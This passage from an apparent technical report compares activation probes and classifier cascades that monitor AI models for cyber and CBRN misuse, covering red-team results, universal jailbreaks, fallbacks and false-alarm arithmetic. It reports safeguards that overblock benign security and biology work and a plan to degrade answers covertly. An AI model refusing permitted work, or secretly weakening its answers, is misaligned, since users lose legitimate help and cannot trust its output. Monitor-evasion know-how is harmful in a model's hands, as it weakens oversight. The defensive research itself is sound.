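| 0.9 | 15.2% |
| 0.3 | 10.7% |
| 0 | 7.9% |

A second classifier that fails on nearly the same attacks as the first is therefore almost useless, even if it is just as accurate.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that, on exchanges from red-teamers, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku-based classifier's than the smaller classifier's scores did. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers order the same exchanges. All three were trained on similar data, but the probe reads the protected model's activations, while the two separate classifiers read the text. A disguise that works against one text classifier may therefore be more likely to work against the other than against the probe.

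The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together missed substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, with all systems set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This is better evidence that the probe adds something useful than its low correlation with the classifier, since random numbers would also correlate poorly. Combining the two text classifiers takes more computation and helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges they used to report the results, which slightly favours the combinations. This probably made little difference for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, because equal weights were already close to the best.

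McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and a different task. A fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was worse than their probe at detecting high-stakes interactions, but a cascade of the two was better than either alone. They, too, averaged the two scores.

Their method for choosing which cases to escalate to the second stage would be harder to use on live traffic. They ranked all the probe's scores and escalated the cases closest to the median. Half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median was probably close to the boundary between high-stakes cases and the rest. In a real service, nearly all requests are harmless, so the median request would be too. The system would then send ordinary requests to the larger model and might miss the most suspicious ones.

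### Results from Anthropic's production system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues evaluated the probe system in a shadow deployment on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real requests, but its decisions do not affect users. The system escalated about 5.5% of requests to the larger classifier and flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated requests were flagged for refusal.

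| System | Refusals per million requests | High-risk vulnerabilities found by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 730 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 380 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 360 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 500 | 1 in 198,000 |

In the newer paper's own comparison, refusals of production traffic fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older design to 0.05%. The paper's headline comparison instead uses the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system, which makes the improvement nearly eightfold. That figure is not directly comparable, because it was an increase over the model's own refusal rate.

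The two systems in the middle of the table refused less than the probe system, but the probe may not be the reason. According to the paper's appendix, each refusal rate comes from that system's first week on production traffic, so the systems probably received different requests. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did in earlier tests, which could also explain part of the difference.

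The shorter conference abstract of the same paper also describes a "production-grade" system, but one that has a refusal rate of 0.036% and uses 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. These figures are for the cascade of two classifiers, without the probe.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack answered all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries is the lowest of the four systems, but it is based on a single discovery. Its exact Poisson 95% confidence interval, about 0.0001 to 0.028, includes the rates of the other three systems. If the probe system and the cascade of two classifiers were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the probe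 system about half the time. The evidence that the probe system uses much less computation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

No one in the bounty programme found an attack on the cascade of two classifiers that answered all eight questions at that level of detail, either. But expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Universal jailbreaks could also be found for the probe system.

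### Results from Google's cascade

Kramár and colleagues report that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about one fiftieth as much. The error is the previous section's weighted average, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

To find the best pair of thresholds, they start by imagining that Flash judges every input. They then give inputs back to the probe one at a time, starting from the lowest and highest scores. For the *k* lowest scores, the change in total error is

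*L*(*k*) = Σᵢ [error if the probe calls input *i* harmless − error if Flash judges it]

with a matching formula for the highest scores. At each step, the method chooses whichever end adds less error for each call to Flash that it saves.

Letting the probe handle some inputs can also reduce errors. Suppose the ten lowest-scoring inputs are all harmless and Flash would wrongly flag one of them. Letting the probe handle them saves ten calls to Flash and removes an error. A cascade can therefore be more accurate than the larger model in it. For the same reason, sending Flash more inputs stops helping at some point, because Flash starts to overrule the probe when the probe was right.

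Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Flash in the second stage did not help. Flash gave a better combination of cost and accuracy at every point, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

The reported savings are not entirely consistent. The paper says the best cascade sends 8% of inputs to Flash in one place and about 3% in another. If every input took the same amount of computation, Flash alone would use about 12 or 33 times as much as the cascade, not the reported 50 times. A fiftyfold saving is still possible if the inputs sent to Flash are shorter than average, which is plausible because the test includes prompts of nearly a million tokens.

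The error bars are also wide, and they overlap for most settings. The probe's error bars reflect how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 versions and again chose the best, while Flash's reflect only the limited size of the test set. Most of the cascade's uncertainty comes from the probe. The researchers also plotted the compute curve by trying different thresholds on the test data. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter, but it may make the cascade look slightly better than it would on new data. The results support using a cascade to save computation, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than Flash.

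### Where delays arise

A monitor that needs a lot of computation can run on other hardware while the model works, so it doesn't necessarily make users wait. Even a monitor that needs little computation can cause a noticeable delay if the reply has to stop until it finishes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report how much computation each of their systems needs, but no delays in milliseconds. The examples below therefore use invented speeds, with the model writing 50 tokens per second and the classifier reading 10,000.

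The first possible delay comes before the reply begins, because an exchange classifier first classifies the prompt alone, and a cautious system would show nothing until it had finished. The protected model also has to process the prompt before it can answer, so a smaller classifier that starts at the same time may finish first and add no delay. A probe uses activations the protected model produces while processing the prompt, so it can score the prompt almost as soon as the model is ready to reply.

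Once the reply has begun, a probe can check every token as the model writes it, while the exchange classifier checks tokens in batches. The model takes half a second to write a batch of 25 tokens. If the system holds the text back until it is checked, the user receives it in bursts, at least half a second late. If the system shows the text immediately, up to 25 unchecked tokens can appear, plus any that the model writes during the check. Smaller batches reduce both problems but require more checks.

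A cascade adds another delay when it escalates, because the second-stage classifier usually has to process the conversation from the beginning. An average exchange in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai traffic contained about 19,900 tokens, which would take 2 seconds to process at the assumed speed. The model could add 100 more tokens to its reply in that time. The developer has to choose between pausing the reply and letting the user read text that the system may be about to block. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not say which Anthropic does.

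The average delay can be misleading when only a few exchanges are paused. If 5.5% of exchanges paused for 2 seconds, the average delay would be 0.11 seconds, but users in the paused exchanges would wait the full 2 seconds. Google's cascade checks the input, so if the system waited for the verdict, the pause would come before the reply and no harmful text would appear before the verdict. OpenAI's second stage may take longer than an ordinary classifier of the same size if it writes out its reasoning before it decides. OpenAI warns that the additional checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, but does not say how long the pauses last.

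Slow checks also let users see more harmful text before a reply stops. For their figure of 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, Sharma and colleagues assume that the reply stops at the token where the score crosses the limit. A system that took another second to act would reveal about 50 more tokens at the assumed writing speed.

Long conversations make this harder, because a classifier that judges a reply in context needs the earlier text for every check. Suppose it reads a prompt of 19,300 tokens and then checks a 600-token reply in 12 batches of 50. If it reprocessed all the earlier text for each check, it would process about 255,000 tokens. Prompt caching, which Anthropic's exchange classifier relies on, stores the classifier's intermediate results so that it processes each token only once, for a total of 19,900.

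Caching does not help the first time a classifier reads a conversation. At the assumed speed, one of Google's 900,000-token test prompts would take 90 seconds to read. The system could avoid this delay by having the second-stage classifier read every conversation from the start, in case the probe later escalates it, but that would use the computation that the cascade is supposed to save. Once a conversation has been escalated, the system could keep the cached results between turns so that the classifier reads only the new text next time. This takes up memory for as long as the conversation might continue.

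## Using one method for cyber and CBRN misuse

Anthropic published its cascade of a probe and a larger classifier as a defence against CBRN misuse, while Google built its probes to detect cyber misuse. A company whose model could help with both has to monitor for both, and it can reuse much of one system when building the other, except the parts that define what counts as harmful.

### What the two domains can share

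| Part of the monitor | Can both domains use the same one? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Yes | The protected model computes them for every token, whatever the subject |
| Serving code | Yes | Smoothing scores, escalating cases and stopping replies work the same way |
| Probe design and training loss | Mostly | Both domains need a score for every token, but the best settings can differ |
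| Data pipeline | Yes, with a new constitution | The steps stay the same, but the rules and examples change |
| Definition of harm | No | Experts in each domain have to decide what to forbid |
| Labelled examples and hard negatives | No | Harmless questions about network security teach a probe little about chemistry |
| Threshold | No | The scores and the amount of harmless traffic differ |
| Probe weights | Usually not | Training fits them to one definition of harm |

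Two probes can read the same activations because each only computes a weighted sum. Suppose the kitchen assistant must also keep alcohol away from a guest who does not drink, so the company adds a second probe next to the one for nuts. With three activations per token and invented weights, the scores are:

| Probe | Weights | Constant | Score at "marzipan" (activations 2, 1, −1) | Score at "rum" (activations −1, 2, 2) |
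|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts | 1.5, −0.5, −1 | −1 | 2.5 | −5.5 |
| Alcohol | −1, 0.5, 1 | −1 | −3.5 | 3 |
| Both, with weights and constants added | 0.5, 0, 0 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 |

With a threshold of 0, each separate probe flags only its own ingredient. The combined probe flags neither, because most of the weights cancel out. Training a single probe on both kinds of example would work better than adding the weights, but that probe would still need one weighted sum that is high for nuts and for alcohol and low for all other food. With two probes, the company can also change one definition or threshold without affecting the other.

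Running two all-layer probes on Gemma 3 27B would add only about 0.0025% to the model's own computation. False alarms are a bigger problem. If each probe wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless conversations, together they block between 0.1% and 0.2%. The total is probably close to 0.2%, since few harmless conversations resemble both a cyberattack and a weapons project.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes a data pipeline for chemical weapons that a developer could adapt to cyber misuse. A language model first splits a constitution into separate rules. The pipeline also creates expert and amateur personas, then combines each rule with a persona and a situation, such as role play or an appeal to authority. For every combination, it generates one harmful request and one harmless scientific question on a related topic, so the data always include hard negatives.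 For cyber misuse, the developer would need a new constitution, new personas, and an extra step to create long tasks, because the pipeline produces only single messages.

A probe's weights are specific to one model as well as one domain. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares probes for four families of open models. Any two probes' weights had a cosine similarity below 0.02 in absolute value, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

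The same study found that probes trained on chat models reached an AUROC of only about 0.7 on the corresponding base models. Tsatsos found almost no loss when he moved probes from base models to chat models, so reuse may depend on the direction of transfer or on the probe. The training procedure was easier to reuse than the probes themselves. A Llama probe trained at the layer that had worked best for Mistral still reached an AUROC of 1.000. A company with four models and two domains should generally expect to train eight sets of probe weights, but may need only one training procedure.

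### How cyber and CBRN misuse differ

Schwarz describes the correct label for a request as a function of three things:

*H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*)

*H* is the label, *T* the text, *I* the user's intent and *C* the context of use, which includes the user's role, the target and any authorisation. A probe's only evidence about *I* and *C* comes from the text. The more a domain's labels depend on facts outside the text, the more errors even the best possible text classifier will make.

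Whether a cyber request is misuse depends heavily on facts such as whether the owner of a company's network agreed to have it tested. Without that agreement, the test is a crime rather than a paid job. Harmful requests also resemble defensive work and ordinary programming, which are far more common. A policy can draw finer distinctions, but they are specific to cybersecurity. Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 5, for example, permits searches for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs.

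With CBRN weapons, the harm more often lies in specific information. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot how to produce the most tightly controlled chemical agents, so the text of a request or reply is often enough to label it. Biology is harder to label because vaccine and disease research uses many of the same methods as weapons work. *Segment-Level Coherence* reports that its probe still did worse on professional conversations full of technical terms, especially long ones. A sustained expert discussion can produce model activations similar to those from a conversation with someone planning an attack.

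The domains also differ in what an attacker can do with a partial success. Universal jailbreaks matter most for CBRN, where a novice needs reliable help with many steps. In cyber, an attacker can run the code a model provides, see whether it works and ask for corrections, so a jailbreak that works on only one task could still lead to serious damage. This may be why universality is only one of the four measures Anthropic uses to rate cyber jailbreaks. The others are how much the jailbreak adds to the attacker's abilities, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it.

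An agent can also carry out a cyberattack itself by running commands, so if a monitor reacts only after a command has run, the damage may already have happened. But after a harmful reply about a CBRN weapon, someone still has to obtain materials and do physical work, which gives the provider or the police some time to act on a late warning.

### Context length and error rates

These differences affect how much text a monitor needs. In the CBRN data used by *Segment-Level Coherence*, an exchange averages about 3,000 tokens, enough for a question, a detailed answer and perhaps a code agreed on earlier. A long cyber task can use far more. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a network. That is about 100 times the maximum input length of the Gemini model that Google's probes monitored, though some of the total may be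 the same text processed repeatedly.

An agent that works for so long has to drop or summarise earlier text. A conversation-level monitor may then lose access to the user's original instructions or to an early refusal. For long cyber tasks, a developer may need to keep a running record of suspicious signs as well as the probe's score. A weapons project can also extend over weeks of conversation, though, and the 3,000-token average reflects how researchers built their datasets, not how real attackers behave.

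The domains also need different limits on false alarms. Suppose that a million harmless requests include 300,000 about programming and 3,000 about advanced biology or chemistry, and that each monitor makes mistakes only within its own field:

| Monitor | Harmless requests in its field | Share wrongly blocked | Blocked requests | Share of all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 300,000 | 0.1% | 300 | 0.03% |
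| CBRN | 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 0.015% |

In this invented example, the CBRN monitor blocks half as much traffic as the cyber monitor, yet a scientist is 50 times as likely as a programmer to have a harmless request blocked. The refusal rate for all traffic can be low even when the error rate in a small field is high. In cyber, there are so many programming requests that even a low error rate is noticeable. A developer therefore needs to measure false alarms within each field and set each threshold accordingly.

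### Why results from one domain do not settle the other

Anthropic's published probe missed a smaller share of CBRN attacks than Google's selected design did of cyber attacks, but this does not show that CBRN misuse is easier to detect. Anthropic's probe read every layer and scored the reply as well as the input, whereas Google's read one layer and scored only the input. The tests also used different models, attacks and thresholds, and Anthropic counted only attacks that had drawn a harmful reply.

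In Appendix A of Google's paper, Kramár and colleagues also tested their probe designs on tasks other than detecting cyber misuse. Using Gemma 2 9B, an open base model, they trained each design 100 times per dataset on public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics, and on one about whether a description is short. Across the nine datasets for which they list results, the median AUROC was 0.983 for the attention probe, 0.979 for the design they had selected for cyber misuse, and 0.951 for a logistic regression from an earlier study.

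These results show that the designs can learn other tasks. The researchers trained new weights for every dataset and tested them on the same kind of data, so the results do not show whether a trained probe works on a new task. None of the datasets concerned CBRN weapons. Kramár and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to other kinds of misuse, but list tests in more domains as future work.

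The ranking of the designs also changed. The attention probe had missed most of Google's long cyber attacks, but it ranked first in Appendix A, where the training and test data had no comparable mismatch. Google's simple linear probe reached only 0.815, probably because the researchers had tuned the training settings for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Shared training code can therefore put one design at a disadvantage even when the domains don't differ.

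*Segment-Level Coherence* comes closer to the question by training the same kind of probe separately for biology, chemistry and general high-stakes conversations. Its method builds on Anthropic's. During training, it averages the *K* highest 16-token window scores, with *K* = 8, so that one high window is not enough:

*z*(exchange) = (*z̄*₍₁₎ + *z̄*₍₂₎ + … + *z̄*₍₈₎) / 8

Here *z̄*₍₁₎ is the highest window score, *z̄*₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. But eight consecutive windows overlap by nine tokens, so a short burst of alarming words can still raise all eight scores. The method also adds a penalty when the scores within a harmless exchange are uneven.

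The researchers measured the area under the curve on the logarithmic scale that emphasises low false positive rates. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Domain | Probe | Separately fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82.15% | 82.40% |
| Chemistry | 76.33% | 66.39% |
| General high-stakes conversations | 66.50% | 74.00% |

The probe performed as well as the classifier in biology, better in chemistry and worse on general conversations. The improvement over Anthropic's training method was 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points in chemistry, depending on the model, but only 0.3 to 1.1 points on general conversations. The researchers suggest that the general results were weaker because the general examples averaged only about 300 tokens and no experts had checked the rules behind their labels.

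The best activations for a probe to read also depended on the domain. Besides attention, each layer has an MLP, which processes each token separately. The layer adds the outputs of both to a running total called the residual stream. In chemistry, probes on the MLP outputs worked best for all three models and beat probes on the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points. In biology, attention outputs were best for two of the three models. Since the best settings differed between two subjects within CBRN, the settings for either may not suit cyber misuse.

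Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless science than the text classifiers did, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give no figure. A cyber probe could have the same problem with harmless security work, and setting its threshold using general chat would not reveal the problem.

### The nuclear classifier

A company may need outside help to define harm in areas such as nuclear weapons. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear misuse with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, and announced it in August 2025. The NNSA knows which questions are dangerous but must keep much of that knowledge secret, while Anthropic must protect the privacy of the users whose conversations could test a classifier.

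The cooperation began with red-teaming. NNSA staff had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of tests in a secure environment, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate possible weapons work from discussions of energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed the company to use it.

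Anthropic turned the list into a real-time classifier and tested it on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts, which the company wrote based on examples from the NNSA. The agency checked the classifications, and Anthropic refined the system over several rounds. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and missed the other 5.2%. It flagged none of the harmless prompts, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected this.

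The published percentages also show roughly how many harmless prompts the test contained. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if *q* is the harmful share of the test,

0.052 · *q* = 0.038, which gives *q* ≈ 0.73

About 27% of the prompts were therefore harmless, or around 80 out of 300. With no false alarms among 80 independent cases, the 95% upper limit for the true false positive rate is

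1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

The result is encouraging but cannot show that the classifier is accurate enough for live traffic, where nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless. Synthetic prompts may also be easier to label than real ones, and repeated refinement may have fitted the classifier to the test's style.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on some Claude traffic. It flagged deliberately harmful prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East were in the news. Hierarchical summarization, a later step that reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these news-related conversations as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic.

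The classifier's results are evidence about which parts of a monitor a developer has to rebuild for each domain. The NNSA's warning signs would be useless in a cyber filter, but the same procedure of expert rules, synthetic tests and repeated review could work there. The results are not evidence about activations, because the announcement does not describe the classifier as a probe.

### What happens when a probe moves to a new domain

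To test transfer directly, a researcher could train one probe on cyber misuse, one on CBRN misuse and one on both, then test all three in each domain. The three probes would have to use the same model, layers and training method. The researcher would need to report errors at the original threshold as well as the AUROC.

Jailbreaks would make the results harder to interpret. If the cyber and CBRN examples used the same kinds of jailbreak, a probe might transfer between the two domains because it had learned to detect the jailbreaks rather than the harm. Such a probe could still be useful as the first stage of a cascade, but it would miss plainly worded harmful requests. The test should therefore include harmful requests without jailbreaks and harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

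None of the studies discussed here made this comparison between cyber and CBRN misuse. The nearest evidence comes from Schwarz, whose broadly trained probes blocked most of the harmless requests in his matched pairs. They blocked few requests from XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so a developer who used only that test would not have noticed the overblocking.

Setting new thresholds did not solve the problem. When Schwarz chose them on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, without changing the probes' weights, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still between 22.9% and 32.9%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data blocked fewer harmless requests, but detected only 20% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. Simple classifiers that used only the words also lost accuracy on the pairs, so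 the problem probably came more from the training data than from the use of activations.

These results suggest that a developer who moves a probe to a new domain needs to retrain its weights on labelled examples from that domain, not just adjust its threshold. The evidence is indirect because Schwarz moved probes from broad to closely matched requests, not from one kind of weapon to another.

Some probes work on subjects they weren't trained on. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers about the other two. This may not extend to misuse, because lies about different subjects are the same kind of act, while harmful cyber and chemistry requests may have little in common except that a company's policy forbids both. Perfect scores in all six pairings of training and test subject also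 suggest that the test was easy.

### Anthropic's move from CBRN to cyber

Anthropic has since applied its probe design to cyber misuse, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. As in the CBRN system, a probe screens all traffic, a trained language-model classifier checks whatever the probe flags, and both contribute to the final decision. Anthropic says it modelled the approach on its Constitutional Classifiers.

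The company trained its cyber classifiers on separate data. It took exchanges that broke its cyber rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about. It then added attacks from automated red-teamers over several rounds and gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, because these could enable widespread abuse. The card does not state whether the cyber probe has its own weights or which layers it reads, although separate training data would normally lead to separate weights.

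Anthropic also changed how it tested robustness. Its CBRN tests graded the detail in a model's answers. In the cyber tests, an attacking model had to complete a concrete task in an isolated environment, such as a simulated ransomware attack, and a program checked whether it had succeeded. The attacking model could call Claude up to 400 times, learn which attempts had failed, and return to an earlier point to try another approach. These tests resemble an adaptive attack more closely than trying a fixed collection of old jailbreaks does. Because a program checks the result, nobody has to judge whether a partial answer would have helped anyone.

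Anthropic reports a very low success rate for these attacks, similar to the rate for Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards were almost the same. Among outside testers, Trajectory Labs completed one of the example tasks in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none with 150 attempts per task.

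Human testers spent much less time attacking Opus 5 than the 1,736 hours spent red-teaming the CBRN system, although testers had already attacked Fable 5 with the same tasks. The results also cover the whole system, including Claude's own refusals, so they do not show how much the probe contributed.

For some of its coverage tests, Anthropic had a language model grade real conversations about finding security flaws, which its monitoring probes had picked out. This is an efficient way to find relevant cases among ordinary programming conversations. However, the sample leaves out whatever the probes missed, so it can be used to measure how often the full system blocks flagged work, but not how many attacks escaped the first stage.

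## What happens after a flag: blocked replies, false alarms and verified users

When a monitor flags an exchange, the developer can stop the reply, refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model or review the user's account. It can also lift the block for users whose identity and work it has checked. These responses differ in how much they hinder attackers and how much they inconvenience harmless users, who trigger far more flags than attackers do.

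### Refusals, fallbacks and hidden limits

A refusal denies an attacker the model's help but leaves a harmless user without an answer. Anthropic chose a milder response, called a fallback, for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber filter, so a request for ransomware should still be refused.

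A fallback also changes where the developer should set the threshold. Suppose that answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, refusing is better when

1,000 · *p* > 1 · (1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.1%

If a fallback is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, the 1 on the right becomes 0.1 and the best threshold falls to about 0.01%, assuming the weaker model gives an attacker no useful help. A developer with a good fallback model therefore has reason to flag more requests, and Anthropic did set Fable 5's filters very broadly.

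Another option is to make the model less useful without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this for requests about developing advanced language models, a separate concern from cyber and CBRN misuse. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's description of the methods, which included changing the user's prompt and altering the model's activations. Anthropic expected these methods to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

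The argument for hiding a safeguard is that attackers who can see a block can reword their request until it gets through. A visible filter therefore has to block a wider range of requests to be equally safe. But users who know that hidden limits exist may distrust every poor answer, including the great majority that no filter affected. After protests, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with visible fallbacks within 48 hours. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might experience more false positives. Fable 5's fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry had been visible from the start, so attackers could already test those filters by rewording requests.

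### How many flags are false

In its trial on production traffic, Anthropic's cascade of a probe and a larger classifier flagged about 500 of every million requests for refusal. Suppose that 10 exchanges in a million were harmful and that the system caught 9 of them. The other 491 flags would be false:

491 / 500 = 98.2%

About 98% of the flags would therefore fall on harmless exchanges, even though the false positive rate would be only 0.049%. That share depends on how common harmful exchanges are as much as on the classifier. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 35% of the flags would be false.

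Such a high share of false flags may be tolerable if each flag leads to an answer from a weaker model, but it would not be if each flag closed an account. In the first example, if every flag came from a different user, the company would shut out about 55 harmless users for every attacker it caught.

Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but weaker than they would be if false alarms were random. In that case, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% would flag both of two given harmless exchanges about once in 4 million cases. But a toxicologist whose first question triggers the filter will probably trigger it again with the next one. The number of flags can't separate an attacker from a specialist, so a person or another system has to examine what the flagged exchanges were about.

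False alarms also add up over a long conversation, as they do over Gao's repeated checks on an agent. With independent errors and a rate of 0.05% per exchange, the chance of at least one in a harmless conversation of 100 exchanges would be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

In practice, a question that triggers the filter can keep triggering it as long as the question stays in the conversation history. False alarms therefore probably affect fewer conversations than this, but they may make those conversations unusable.

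The same arithmetic helps in comparing published figures. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, while the earlier system's 0.05% is a share of exchanges. If a session contained 100 exchanges and flags were independent, the two rates would be almost the same. If it contained 20, then 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't give the average session length, so readers can't tell from the figure how much more often Fable 5's filters trigger than the earlier system's.

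### What Anthropic blocked in spring and summer 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests. Anthropic introduced them for its Opus models with Opus 4.7, which the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) dates to 16 April. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two blocked categories. "Prohibited use" covers work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" covers work that attackers and defenders both do, such as exploiting a security flaw. Security professionals could apply to have the dual-use block lifted, but not the prohibited-use block.

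Fable 5 belongs to a more capable class of models that Anthropic calls Mythos. The company released the same underlying model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, for a small group of organisations that defend important software. After the launch, Anthropic published the rules that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should follow:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
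|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding an attack from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
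| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, although some false alarms will occur |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks. With this margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who slightly disguises a harmful request is less likely to succeed. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

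The biology and chemistry rules were broader still. Earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 handed off most requests in both fields. Anthropic gave two reasons. It was worried that well-resourced groups could use the model for dangerous research, and the model had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. They did better than specialized protein models without being trained for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

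### Complaints about overblocking

Security researchers and biologists soon complained. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. CSO noted that if broader testing confirmed this, the classifiers might be detecting cybersecurity as a topic instead of separating harmless from malicious work. Anthropic's rules in the table class incident response as benign, so these were probably false alarms.

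In biology, Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The prion question differs from Lee's examples because Anthropic's policy was intended to block almost all biology. A more accurate classifier trained on the same policy would have blocked the question too.

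Fallbacks occur in 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varies widely by user. A novelist may never see one. A biologist who uses Fable 5 for work may see one in nearly every session, so the model's release changed very little for them.

The scores of later models give a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance on ordinary work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next two versions in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. They are the same model with different safeguards, so most of the gap of 5.1 points probably comes from tasks that Fable 5.1 passed to Opus 4.8, though chance may explain some of it.

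The older Fable 5 scored 42.0% on the same test, below the 52.3% scored by Claude Opus 5, which belongs to a less capable class of models and has narrower safeguards. Fallbacks may also explain part of that difference. But some of the blocked tasks may have involved real dual-use security work, so the gap does not measure only mistaken blocks.

The gap was much smaller for the newest pair of models on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, and attributes the difference to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. The two tests contain different tasks, so this does not show that the safeguards improved between versions.

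### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic acknowledged from the beginning that the safeguards would catch harmless requests. Its main argument for accepting this, given in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), is that a broad classifier let the company release the model while it worked on a more precise one. Waiting for the precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

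Thezvi makes the same argument from the user's side. Without the broad filters, he writes, people would have had Opus 4.8 all the time rather than Fable 5 with fewer fallbacks, and anyone who dislikes Fable 5's restrictions can still choose Opus. This is a good defence of the launch, but it weakens over time because it justifies a broad filter only while a narrower one would be unsafe.

The other argument is that legitimate and dangerous work in biology can be hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably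 maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

A state programme is a different threat from the novice in Anthropic's earlier work on CBRN misuse. Experts can check a model's answers and need help with only a few hard steps, which may look exactly like legitimate research. If experts are the main concern, the filter has to cover a large part of professional biology as well as explicit questions about weapons. This explains why virology and toxicology stayed blocked for longer than school biology, but not why the filter had to catch questions about prions, since answering them would not help an expert.

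### Tests of the deployed safeguards

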